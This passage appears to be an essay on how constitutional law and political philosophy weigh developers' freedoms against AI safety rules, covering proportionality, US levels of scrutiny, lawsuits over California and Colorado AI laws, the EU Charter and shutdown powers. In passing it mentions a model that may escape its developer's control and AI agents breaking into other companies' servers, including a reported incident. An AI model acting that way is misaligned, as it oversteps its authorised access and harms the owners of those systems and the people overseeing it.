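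The priority Rawls gives to basic liberties would rule out a ban meant to help the national AI industry grow. It would not automatically rule out a ban meant to protect patients, because the integrity of the person is also on his list of basic liberties. The two liberties would then have to be adjusted to each other, which looks a lot like balancing. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had complained that Rawls's earlier work gave no satisfactory criterion for such adjustments, and the lecture was partly an attempt to supply one. Rawls also required the priority only where social conditions allow people to exercise these liberties effectively, so it may not apply in a society that is collapsing.

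Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, called rights trumps because the holder of a right can defeat a policy even if it would benefit the community as a whole. He did not believe in a general right to liberty. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he wrote that he had no political right to drive up Lexington Avenue in New York, and that the general interest was reason enough to make it one-way. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) he described the liberty that people do have a right to as the part of a person's freedom that the community cannot take away without compromising their dignity, by denying them either equal concern or an essential part of their responsibility for their own life.

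In the opening chapter of *Essays on Freedom and Proportionality* (2025), a volume edited by Dimitrios Kyritsis, the Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis explains how a right can trump a policy. The right wins because the state's reason for the policy is an insult, so the right need not be infinitely more important than the policy. For example, a city that bans feeding birds in the park because it thinks the hobby is worthless makes a judgement that belongs to each person. The same ban would not be an insult if its purpose were to protect public health.

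The researcher therefore holds a trump if officials silence her because they dislike her opinions or think the public can't be trusted with bad news about AI. If they honestly want to keep criminals out of hospitals, she probably has none, even if they have overestimated the danger. Tsakyrakis similarly argues that a traffic rule based on mistaken research is a bad rule but doesn't violate human rights. So trumps are of limited use to AI developers, who usually complain that regulators have misjudged the risks.

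### Which developer freedoms qualify

Rawls counts a liberty as basic if people need it to develop and use two abilities over a complete life: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue their own view of what makes life worthwhile. Freedoms of inquiry and expression pass this test fairly easily, because citizens who may not investigate whether a powerful technology is safe, or report what they find, cannot properly judge how their society is handling it. But the test concerns citizens, so a company qualifies at most through the people who work for it or read its papers.

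Training a model is a harder case because it can be research or manufacturing. A university laboratory that studies how models deceive people trains them to learn something, while a company building next year's product is mostly manufacturing. Releasing weights is similarly mixed, since it gives researchers something to study and also distributes a product. A court could protect only the runs and releases that serve inquiry, but companies can describe almost any training run as research. The court would need some observable evidence, such as whether the company publishes the results.

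The freedom to profit from sales hardly qualifies for firmer protection. Rawls counted personal property as a basic liberty because people need some material basis for independence and self-respect. He excluded the right to own means of production because he did not think people needed it to develop or use the two abilities. He left the question of such ownership to later stages of lawmaking, when people know more about their society's circumstances. A developer forced to stop selling access can still demand a good reason, and its customers' losses still count in ordinary balancing.

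Defenders of economic liberty reject this ranking. Tsakyrakis traces their tradition to John Locke, who held that people enter society to preserve their property, though he also allowed governments to regulate it. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick hold that property rights limit what anyone may do to the owner, even to increase general welfare. In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), John Tomasi uses Rawls's own test to argue, against Rawls, that economic liberties should be basic too, because people can build their lives around a business as much as around a faith.

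Tomasi's argument works well for a shopkeeper, and it also covers a founder who has given her career to AI. It gives much weaker support to shareholders. Even for the founder, it supports a freedom to run a business, which is compatible with safety rules like those airlines and drug companies accept.

### Is there a freedom to impose risk?

All four devices assume that the developer has a freedom to protect. On the wide view, rights provisionally cover anything a person wants to do, and the state must justify every limit. Germany's Constitutional Court takes this view, and has counted feeding pigeons in public squares and riding through public woods as exercises of a right. On the narrow view, freedom ends where other people's reasonable interests begin. In Kyritsis's example from the Covid-19 pandemic, some scholars argue that nobody has even a provisional right to endanger the public by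 carrying a contagious virus, so the state can restrict an infected person without having to outweigh any such right.

Suppose a company wants to train a model that may escape its control. On the wide view, a ban interferes with the company's freedom, and the government must show that the danger justifies the interference. On the narrow view, if the risk is unreasonable, the ban takes away nothing the company was entitled to, so the government doesn't have to weigh the company's loss against the danger.

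Tsakyrakis defends the narrow view with Dworkin's example of an interest in killing one's critics. He argues that giving this interest even slight weight distorts the reasoning from the start. Matthias Klatt replies in the same volume that a wide starting point is harmless, because a morally minor interest gets little weight and is easily outweighed. Kai Möller makes a more troubling objection to the narrow view. It is very hard to tell whether a measure denies someone equal concern and respect without examining its justification, so the narrow view requires much the same analysis under another name.

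For frontier AI, Möller seems to be right. Whether a training run imposes an unreasonable risk depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what the run is for, and a judge who balances would consider the same things. The narrow view does settle clear cases, such as a company that knowingly lets its model attack strangers' computers. In uncertain cases, its main effect is probably to change who must prove what.

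There is also a position between the two. Damian Cueni, another contributor to *Essays on Freedom and Proportionality*, points out that a presumption of liberty can give people a larger area of freedom, or only an institutional right to complain when the state restricts them. A legal system could let developers demand reasons for a compulsory pause without treating their wish to take risks with other people's lives as valuable in itself.

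In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked whether rights that forbid harming people without their consent also forbid a one-in-a-million chance of harming them. If they do, nobody may drive a car. But if rights never forbid mere risk, a man who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head violates the stranger's rights only if the gun goes off. Nozick doubted that the natural-rights tradition had a principled way to decide which risks violate rights.

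He proposed that people may forbid some risky acts but must sometimes compensate the person they stop. Nearly everyone drives, and ordinary life depends on it, so those who gain safety from banning an epileptic from driving owe him compensation for the disadvantage. They owe nothing to the man with the revolver, or to someone with an unusual and dangerous manufacturing process. Training a frontier model is more like the manufacturing process, since very few companies do it. A law that barred one group of people from using AI tools that everyone else relied on would be closer to the epileptic's case.

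### Whose liberty and whose safety

In a 2003 article, written after the September 11 attacks, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to the image of balancing liberty against security. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* (Meisels, 2005) sets out his argument. When politicians talk of giving up some of "our" liberty for "our" security, they suggest that each person gives up a little liberty and gains a little security. But Waldron wrote that "the real diminution in liberty may affect some people more than others". The new American measures applied more to foreign residents than to citizens, and he expected further ones to affect mostly Arabs. He also wanted evidence that a restriction would make people substantially safer, since a government may act merely to calm an angry public. He warned that states rarely use a new power only for its original purpose.

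Policies can also distribute safety unequally. In *Safety and security* (2012), Waldron considers a policy that makes many people more secure by making some less secure. A government that only maximises the number of safe people would approve it. But if security is a basic right, everyone is owed at least a minimum, and the number of people who gain is not enough to justify the policy.

Waldron distrusts trading a minority's liberty for the majority's security. A limit on frontier training resembles that trade, since it restricts a few rich companies to make nearly everyone safer, but his argument mostly supports the bystanders here. The companies are hardly a vulnerable minority, and the danger comes from their own work. Without the limit, developers and their customers benefit while bystanders, many of whom will never use the product, bear a risk they did not choose. His argument supports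 the people under restriction in other cases, such as the export controls on Anthropic's models, which singled out foreign nationals for their nationality rather than for anything they had done.

The ban on publishing the researcher's method is harder to assess. It takes away some of her freedom and protects some hospitals, because criminals don't learn the method from her. But it may leave other hospitals less safe, because criminals could discover the method on their own while independent security experts who could have helped don't know about it. Much of the tradeoff is therefore between some hospitals' safety and others', which a judge would miss by weighing only liberty against security.

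People's circumstances also affect how they judge such trades. Colgate University's *How does a country balance its national security with civil liberties* (2022) describes a cartoon in which a civil-liberties group in the suburbs denounces plans for stronger police powers. Many people who lived with violent crime seemed willing to give up some freedom for safety. Developers who defend the freedom to take risks with AI resemble the suburban group in that they enjoy most of the freedom, but differ in that a large enough catastrophe would affect them too.

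### Should safety research have firmer protection?

The freedom to publish safety research is the strongest candidate for firmer protection. Its defenders say that society needs it to correct errors, that governments tend to undervalue it, and that weighing it case by case gradually weakens it.

The claim about errors is well founded. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside investigators disputed OpenAI's account of what its agents had been trying to do. Without such reports, the public would have only the company's version. Rawls allowed a liberty to count as basic solely because it is essential to securing the others, so a freedom to expose dangerous mistakes could qualify. The argument is strongest for disclosing a flaw and the evidence for it, and weaker for publishing step-by-step instructions, which other experts can often check in private. It fails if publication itself causes irreversible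 harm.

Whether governments undervalue the freedom depends on whose freedom it is. Officials have reason to suppress too much research, because they will be blamed for permitting a paper that later helps an attacker but will probably never hear about it if they suppress a useful one. Fear makes this worse because, as Waldron observes, it does not reliably match the actual danger. An independent researcher whose work embarrasses a ministry therefore has good reason to want protection from officials. Large developers can protect themselves much better, and California's retreat on compulsory audits suggests that its legislature does consider the burdens on companies.

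Case-by-case weighing can erode a freedom because each restriction looks small. Suppose a regulator reviews 20 papers separately. Each ban is a light interference (1), and each paper threatens a moderate harm (2) on plausible evidence (1/2), so W is 1 every time and the regulator may ban all 20. Together the bans could leave a whole field without a public record, a serious loss that is left out of all 20 calculations. The harms add up too, so a fair review would have to total both sides. Borowski supplies a partial answer, which is that each act of balancing produces a rule for similar cases. One good judgment can therefore protect many later papers, but a bad one can suppress them. Czarnocki reports that critics accuse the proportionality test of "rights relativism", and replies that judges' discretion is acceptable as long as they give their reasons openly and people can challenge the decision.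 That reply assumes that those affected have the money and patience to challenge each ban, as OpenAI does but a doctoral student often does not.

Suppose a court accepts all three claims and gives expression the highest abstract weight. The government will answer that the right to life has the highest abstract weight too. For the ban on the researcher's method, this gives:

W = (2 × 4 × 1) / (4 × 4 × 1/2) = 1

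Raising both sides leaves them tied, as they were before. Some people would go further and always put safety first. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considers the idea that rights may be worth nothing without security. His later chapter, *Safety and security*, denies that this would give security absolute priority. If people valued security only as a condition for enjoying their rights, it would be perverse to devote everything to security and nothing to the rights. He adds that people also value survival for its own sake. Life can therefore have as much weight as expression without always overriding it.

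A small protected core holds up better against this reply, because merely stating that a model is dangerous seldom helps anyone to kill. An evidence threshold also holds up, since it requires the government to provide proof and does not rank expression above life. But reliable evidence about a kind of disaster that has never happened may not be available until one occurs.

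## How strongly the law protects speech, research, business and computing

American constitutional law already has an evidence threshold like this, but only for some freedoms. When someone challenges a statute, a United States court picks a level of scrutiny, meaning how strict a justification it will demand, before it looks at the facts. The level depends mainly on which freedom the statute restricts. Courts in the European Union apply the proportionality test to every freedom, but more strictly to some than to others. If the company training Alder sues over a safety duty in the United States, the first argument will be about what kind of activity the duty restricts.

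### Three levels of scrutiny

Courts use rational basis review for ordinary economic regulation, and almost every law survives it. A law stands if it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim. The government does not have to prove anything, because the challenger must rule out every legitimate reason that legislators might have had. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said a legislature may act on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

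Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on advertising and other commercial speech, and to laws that burden expression for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a noise limit at concerts. The government must show that its aim is important, that the law really advances it, and that the law does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that single out speech by its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, so it usually loses if a less restrictive law would work. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) notes that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. The table gives a plausible example of each level of scrutiny.

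| Level | Who must prove what | Duty on Alder's developer that might get this level |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The challenger must exclude every legitimate reason for the law | A safety test before sale, if the court sees Alder as an ordinary product |
| Intermediate | The government must show an important aim and a reasonably close fit | A limit on publishing Alder's code because of what the code does when run |
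| Strict | The government must show a compelling aim and a narrowly tailored law | A ban on papers about Alder's flaws |

The levels of scrutiny differ most from Alexy's method at the lowest level, rational basis review. An indefinite ban on selling Alder is a serious interference. If it guards against a serious harm on the weakest evidence, it scores 4 under the weight formula, which makes it unconstitutional by a wide margin. The same ban could easily survive rational basis review, because the government would not have to produce evidence. At the highest level, strict scrutiny is harder to satisfy than Alexy's method, because it adds an evidence threshold to a high abstract weight for speech. The levels make cases more predictable once the level is settled, but they also give lawyers on both sides a strong reason to fight over which one applies.

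### Code as speech

In the 1990s the United States government classed strong encryption as a munition and required an export licence to post an encryption program online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about his encryption program, Snuffle, together with its source code. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with him that source code was speech. Three years later a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the licence rule was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they speak.

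The panel limited its ruling to source code, which cryptographers use to explain their ideas to one another. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its export rules before the new hearing took place, so the *Bernstein* opinion, though famous, is not binding on any court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, the Second Circuit applied the same reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a case about a website that posted a program for breaking the copy protection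 on DVDs. The court agreed that the program was partly speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order targeted what the program did.

American law treats code as speech, but this argument wins fewer cases than people expect. If a government restricts code because of what it does, courts will probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which the government can satisfy with decent evidence.

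### Training runs, weights and outputs

No appeals court has decided whether these cases cover model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the cases do not. Engineers write, read and discuss the algorithms used to train and run a model, so those algorithms are probably protected, especially in universities. Weights are different because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one at a time and because, in their view, weights are instructions to a machine, like compiled software. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers but whose lift shafts are purely functional.

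They also set out the opposing view, that a language model's function is to produce expression, so nobody can separate its functional parts from its expressive ones. Another problem with their argument is that nobody reads the bytes of a music file either, and the First Amendment surely protects the music, so illegibility cannot be what excludes weights. A better reason is that a music file always produces the song somebody chose to record, while a model produces text its developer never saw. On that reasoning, weights are more like an instrument than a recording, and a developer expresses rather little by publishing them.

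A training run is further still from speech, since it consists of running chips for months. The best argument for protecting it is that speakers need tools. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that large newspapers used. A limit on computing power that applied only to language models would somewhat resemble that tax. But the tax singled out newspapers, while a limit aimed at dangerous capabilities would be unrelated to what a developer wants to say. The analogy would help a developer most if officials had set the limit to punish a company whose chatbot they disliked.

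Legal scholars disagree most sharply about model outputs. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects what a model writes, partly because people have a right to receive information regardless of its source. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no person is communicating through an output that its developer could not foresee. Mark and Scher take a middle position. They expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model as that person's own speech, as they would a painting made with a brush, but not to treat the model as a speaker.

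The middle position works well when someone asks a chatbot to polish a pamphlet. It is much less convincing for agents that act for days without supervision, because there may be no human message to protect. At an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

### Licensing models and classifying research

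A law that required permission to train or release a model would test these distinctions in practice. Mark and Scher examine two such policies. The first, approval regulation, would make developers show that a model is safe before they train it, release its weights or sell access to it, much as drug companies need approval for a medicine. The second would let the government classify dangerous AI research as secret.

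They think approval regulation would probably survive even if a court decided that models involve protected speech. The court would treat it as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful if the procedure contains enough safeguards. The Supreme Court set out the classic safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state law that required a board's approval before a film could be shown. The censor must decide quickly, get a prompt ruling from a judge if it wants to stop the film, and carry the burden of proof.

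That last safeguard is a serious problem for their proposal, because the purpose of approval regulation is to make the developer prove that its model is safe. A quick decision may also be difficult, since a thorough evaluation of a frontier model can take months. The government has a better argument in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), where the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system does not need all of the *Freedman* safeguards. That holding might cover a licence that depended on whether a model could break into computers, but it would not cover one that depended on what the model said about politics.

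Classifying research is much harder to defend. The First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research, though courts may protect commercial research less. Banning publication would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have to show that the research posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. They suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model because it restricts nuclear weapons information even when private scientists produce it. The one well-known court test of that power, *United States v. Progressive*, ended without a final ruling.

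Both work at organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk and favour restricting dangerous models, so their conclusion that classifying research would face such a high bar is more persuasive than the same conclusion from an industry lawyer. They also warn that agencies could not do either of these things on their own authority, because under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise policies of great economic and political importance.

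### How courts treat predictions of danger

Most arguments for restricting frontier AI are predictions. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court considered how much proof a prediction needs. Congress had passed a law that would stop American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government feared that China would use TikTok to collect data on the app's roughly 170 million American users.

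The court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because a worry about data collection has nothing to do with what people say on the app. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to collect data through the app because it had better ways to spy. The judges answered that Congress often has to forecast events without complete evidence and that its forecast deserves substantial deference. The government had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, which was enough even if China had not yet used the app to get the data. The judges upheld the law unanimously but stressed that the ruling was narrow.

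This should encourage a government that wants to limit training runs before a disaster happens. But courts defer much less to predictions when a law targets content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California cited studies linking violent video games to aggression to defend its ban on selling them to minors. The court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the ban, because the state bore the risk of uncertainty and "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

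Courts can apply even the stricter test more leniently when national security is at stake. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, reasoning that any help frees up a group's resources for violence. The government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". Courts would probably treat a content-neutral limit on training AI models as they treated the TikTok law. They would start by treating a ban on publishing AI research like the video game law, and the government would try to move the case closer to *Holder* by describing the danger as a foreign threat.

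How much a court defers also depends on who makes the prediction. Congress held hearings and classified briefings on TikTok over several years, and members of both parties voted for the law. A court may defer less to a single official who orders a shutdown overnight, or to a state legislature that invokes national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility.

### The challenge to California's AB 2013

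The most important pending case challenges a light duty imposed by California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers twelve topics, including who owns the data, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It argued that the state was compelling it to speak, that the summary would reveal trade secrets and so take its property, and that the statute was too vague.

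Courts apply a separate test to compelled disclosures, and it is easier for the government to pass than ordinary intermediate scrutiny. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government may require businesses to publish factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's aim and not unduly burdensome. Courts disagree about whether the test applies only to rules against misleading customers. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that California wants the most lenient test available and the company wants strict scrutiny.

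Judge Jesus Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny in March 2026 when he refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He considered the summary commercial speech because it helps customers compare models. A customer who wants medical advice, for instance, may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He rejected the company's claim that California was trying to influence its chatbot's political views, since nothing in the statute suggested this. He was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to use *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising.

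The company lost its other claims at this stage because it had not supported them with specifics. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but the company had discussed the AI industry in general without showing what was special about its own data. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing. The company also claimed that the word "dataset" was unclear, but the judge noted that it had used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint.

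California won the ruling, but Bernal wrote that the company had "a distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim once both sides had produced evidence. The company might show, for example, that high-level summaries are of little use to customers.

The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting transparency. The Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the argument that such laws let users make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". A free speech organisation's support for the government suggests that the dispute involves more than liberty against regulation, because readers also have an interest in receiving information. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's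 position at the hearing on 18 November 2026. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

### Why the level matters for safety disclosures

AB 2013 is mostly about training data, but the level of scrutiny the Ninth Circuit chooses for it will also affect laws about catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to publish safety information. Sokhansanj and Arnold show how recent cases have made such duties harder to defend. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Ninth Circuit has since struck down warnings about possible cancer risks from the weedkiller glyphosate on the ground that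 scientists disagree about the risks. It also blocked a California law that required online businesses to assess how their products might harm children, because the businesses would have had to give opinions about harmful content.

The court set out more precisely which disclosures a state can require in its 9 November 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosure laws, summarised in National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). By two votes to one, the judges let the state require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. These are facts about a company's operations, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the duty. Reports on emissions by suppliers and customers did not count as commercial speech, because those emissions are too remote from the company's own business. Reports on climate-related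 financial risk did not count either, because they call for subjective predictions. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny to both of these duties and found that they probably violate the First Amendment.

Nobody has yet asked the court to sort SB 53's duties in the same way, so this is a rough guess. A report that an agent broke into another company's servers states a fact about the developer's own product and goes to state officials rather than the public, so the duty to file it looks fairly safe from challenge. A published safety framework describes the developer's own procedures, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that states may require companies to disclose policies they already have. The summary of a catastrophic risk assessment is the most exposed because it is a prediction about a disputed danger, similar to the climate-risk reports.

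California could fairly distinguish the assessment from a climate-risk report, because the assessment concerns the safety of a product the developer sells, while the report covers a company's whole strategy. But if disagreement among scientists is enough to make a glyphosate warning controversial, a statement about whether AI might cause mass deaths is very unlikely to count as uncontroversial.

SB 53 could survive even if a court applied strict scrutiny instead of the lenient test, since preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest. It would be harder to show that a less restrictive law could not achieve the same goal. A developer could argue that sending the assessment confidentially to a regulator would be enough. If a court agreed, officials would still see the information, but independent researchers and journalists would not. Strong protection for the developer's speech would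 then make it harder for other people to study and criticise its models.

Even intermediate scrutiny gives companies a better basis for asking courts to suspend a law while they sue. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group that filed a brief in support of California, told Transformer that repeated requests could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably", though he expects California to win. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that legislators can improve a law's chances in court by asking developers for facts about their products and not for judgments on contested issues. That is sensible advice, but a safety law limited to facts would leave out the developer's view of how dangerous its own model is, which is the judgment outsiders most want to see.

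### The suit over Colorado's AI law

In *xAI v. Weiser* the company claims protection for the way it trains a model. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) sets out the four claims in the company's complaint of April 2026:

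- The law compels speech, because the company would have to change the training and outputs of its chatbot, Grok, to match the state's views.
- It regulates activity that takes place entirely outside Colorado.
- It leaves key terms undefined and is therefore too vague.
- It denies equal protection, because it exempts differential treatment meant to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

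The first claim has the widest consequences. If training choices are expression, a law that makes developers train models to refuse requests for nerve gas recipes also compels speech. The state would have a much stronger reason for that law and might well win in court. But it would have to justify every such rule there, whereas courts barely examine the design rules that makers of cars and medicines routinely follow.

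No court has ruled on these claims. The US Justice Department joined the case on the company's side, and on 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that put enforcement on hold. Both sides had asked for the order, although some reports said the court had blocked the law. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one based on giving people notice, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, 2026). The agreement also covers the new law. The company can renew its request for an injunction after the attorney general adopts the detailed rules, and the state will not enforce the law until two weeks after the court decides that request. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for 26 October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

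The lawsuit therefore helped delay Colorado's law, and perhaps weaken it, before any judge had assessed the arguments. Colorado had other reasons to rewrite the law, which many businesses and some consumer advocates had criticised for two years. In Minnesota, the company's own delay hurt its challenge to a ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images. A judge refused an injunction in September 2026, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed.

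### The European Union's Charter

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects all the relevant freedoms by name, and the differences in wording are revealing.

| Article | Freedom | What the text provides |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Expression | People may receive and impart information "without interference by public authority" |
| 13 | Research | Scientific research "shall be free of constraint" |
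| 16 | Business | The Charter recognises the freedom "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices" |
| 17 | Property | The state may regulate use where the general interest requires it, and must pay fair compensation if it deprives someone of a possession |

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets the same conditions for limiting any Charter right. A limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and pass the proportionality test. On paper, the freedom to sell AI therefore gets more protection in the EU than in the United States, where a ban on sales faces only rational basis review unless the seller can present it as a restriction on speech.

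The Court of Justice treats the freedom to do business as easier to limit than the other freedoms. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), Sky, a satellite broadcaster, had bought the exclusive right to show Europa League football matches in Austria. EU law allowed any other broadcaster to use short extracts in news reports and pay only the extra cost of access to the signal, which in this case was nothing. Sky said this violated its freedom to do business and its right to property.

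The court held that the freedom to conduct a business has a social function, and that public authorities may limit it in a broad range of ways. It still applied the proportionality test. It found that requiring broadcasters to pay a market price for the extracts could discourage some of them from reporting the matches at all. It also noted that the extracts could last no longer than 90 seconds and had to name their source. It concluded that the legislature was entitled to put the public's access to information ahead of Sky's freedom of contract. The property claim failed because the rule already existed when Sky signed its contract.

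A developer that objects to testing or incident reports under Article 16 will probably lose on similar reasoning. It would have a stronger case against a permanent ban on its main business, which might destroy the essence of the freedom to conduct a business. A 90-second extract came nowhere near doing that. Neves (2023), in *The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance*, argues that lawmakers should not treat business freedom as a lesser right or urgency as a sufficient reason to restrict it. She is right that Article 52(1) applies in full, but the case law gives the freedom less force in practice, and she accepts that AI risks can justify interfering with it.

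Research gets more favourable treatment. The AI Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. In *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the Court of Justice found that Hungary's conditions on foreign universities, which threatened to drive the Central European University out of Budapest, violated academic freedom and the freedom to conduct a business. Neither the exemption nor the ruling gives much help to a company that trains a model for sale, even if the training involves a lot of research.

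The court also gives legislators less room when a measure seriously restricts an important personal right. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's communications. European judges therefore also protect some rights more strongly than others, but they adjust the protection gradually, whereas American judges choose between distinct levels. The European approach makes an initial classification error less damaging, but it also makes the outcome harder for a developer to predict.

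### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to extend strict scrutiny to computing. Montana adopted the first law of this kind, the Right to Compute Act, in 2025. The act lets the government restrict people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". It justifies this standard by linking computing to property and free expression, and it defines computational resources to include hardware, software and machine learning.

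The act moves an activity from the lowest level of scrutiny to the highest. A Montana agency that wanted to cap the computing power of a data centre would ordinarily need only a rational reason. Under the act, it must show that the cap is necessary and that no milder measure would work.

The act also imposes a safety duty on anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly. They must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They may write the policy after they start using the system. The duty does not apply to a laboratory that trains a dangerous model without connecting it to infrastructure. The act lists this duty among its examples of compelling interests, along with preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes.

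The American Legislative Exchange Council, which supplies model bills to conservative state legislators, has promoted a right-to-compute bill based on Montana's. By the end of 2025, lawmakers in New Hampshire and Ohio had proposed their own right-to-compute measures.

These laws are weaker than they sound. A state statute cannot limit Congress or federal agencies, and a later legislature can repeal it or pass an exception. Because of the words "for lawful purposes", a state could also outlaw a certain kind of training and then argue that the act no longer protects it, though a court would probably resist such an obvious trick. The bigger objection is that strict scrutiny was built for speech, where judges have good reason to suspect that officials want to silence their critics. A limit on the size of training runs does not usually raise that suspicion. The act also gives a hobbyist's laptop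 and a frontier developer's data centre the same protection, although the hobbyist has a far stronger case for it and poses far less danger.

### Does a long shutdown require compensation?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A developer under a shutdown order keeps its weights and chips but cannot use them, so it would have to claim a regulatory taking. Under *Penn Central* (1978), courts consider how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and what kind of action the government took.

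Temporary orders seldom count as takings. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it said a halt of more than a year deserves special scepticism. *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) is closer to an AI shutdown. During the Second World War the government ordered gold mines to close for nearly three years to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The owners received no compensation because the government had not taken over the mines.

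A developer could answer that a mine keeps its gold, while a frontier model may be worthless after three years because newer models have overtaken it. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court required compensation when a rule removes all economic value from land. But the Court also warned that a new regulation might make other kinds of property worthless, and that owners should be aware of this, at least where the property's only use is for sale or manufacture. Developers who have publicly warned for years that their products could be catastrophic, and have asked for regulation, would also struggle to argue that a restriction upset their expectations.

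Forced disclosure of trade secrets is a better basis for a claim than lost sales, because publication destroys a secret permanently. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property but found a taking only where the government had promised to keep the data confidential. Under Article 17 of the Charter, a temporary shutdown would likewise probably count as regulating the use of property, which governments do not normally have to pay for. This would change in both systems if a government seized a model's weights and ran the model for its own purposes.

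## Government powers to order a slowdown or shutdown

Compensation becomes an issue only if a government has the power to order a shutdown, and few have it for AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. No American instrument written for AI lets officials halt a system that is already running.

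Politicians use the phrase "kill switch" for several powers that affect developers and their customers very differently. A law can require a developer to maintain the ability to shut down its AI system, which leaves the system running. A law can also let officials order a shutdown, which would cut off the developer's customers. A third power lets officials block a release until they are satisfied that the product is safe. This takes away nothing that customers already use, but it prevents the developer from selling the product in the meantime.

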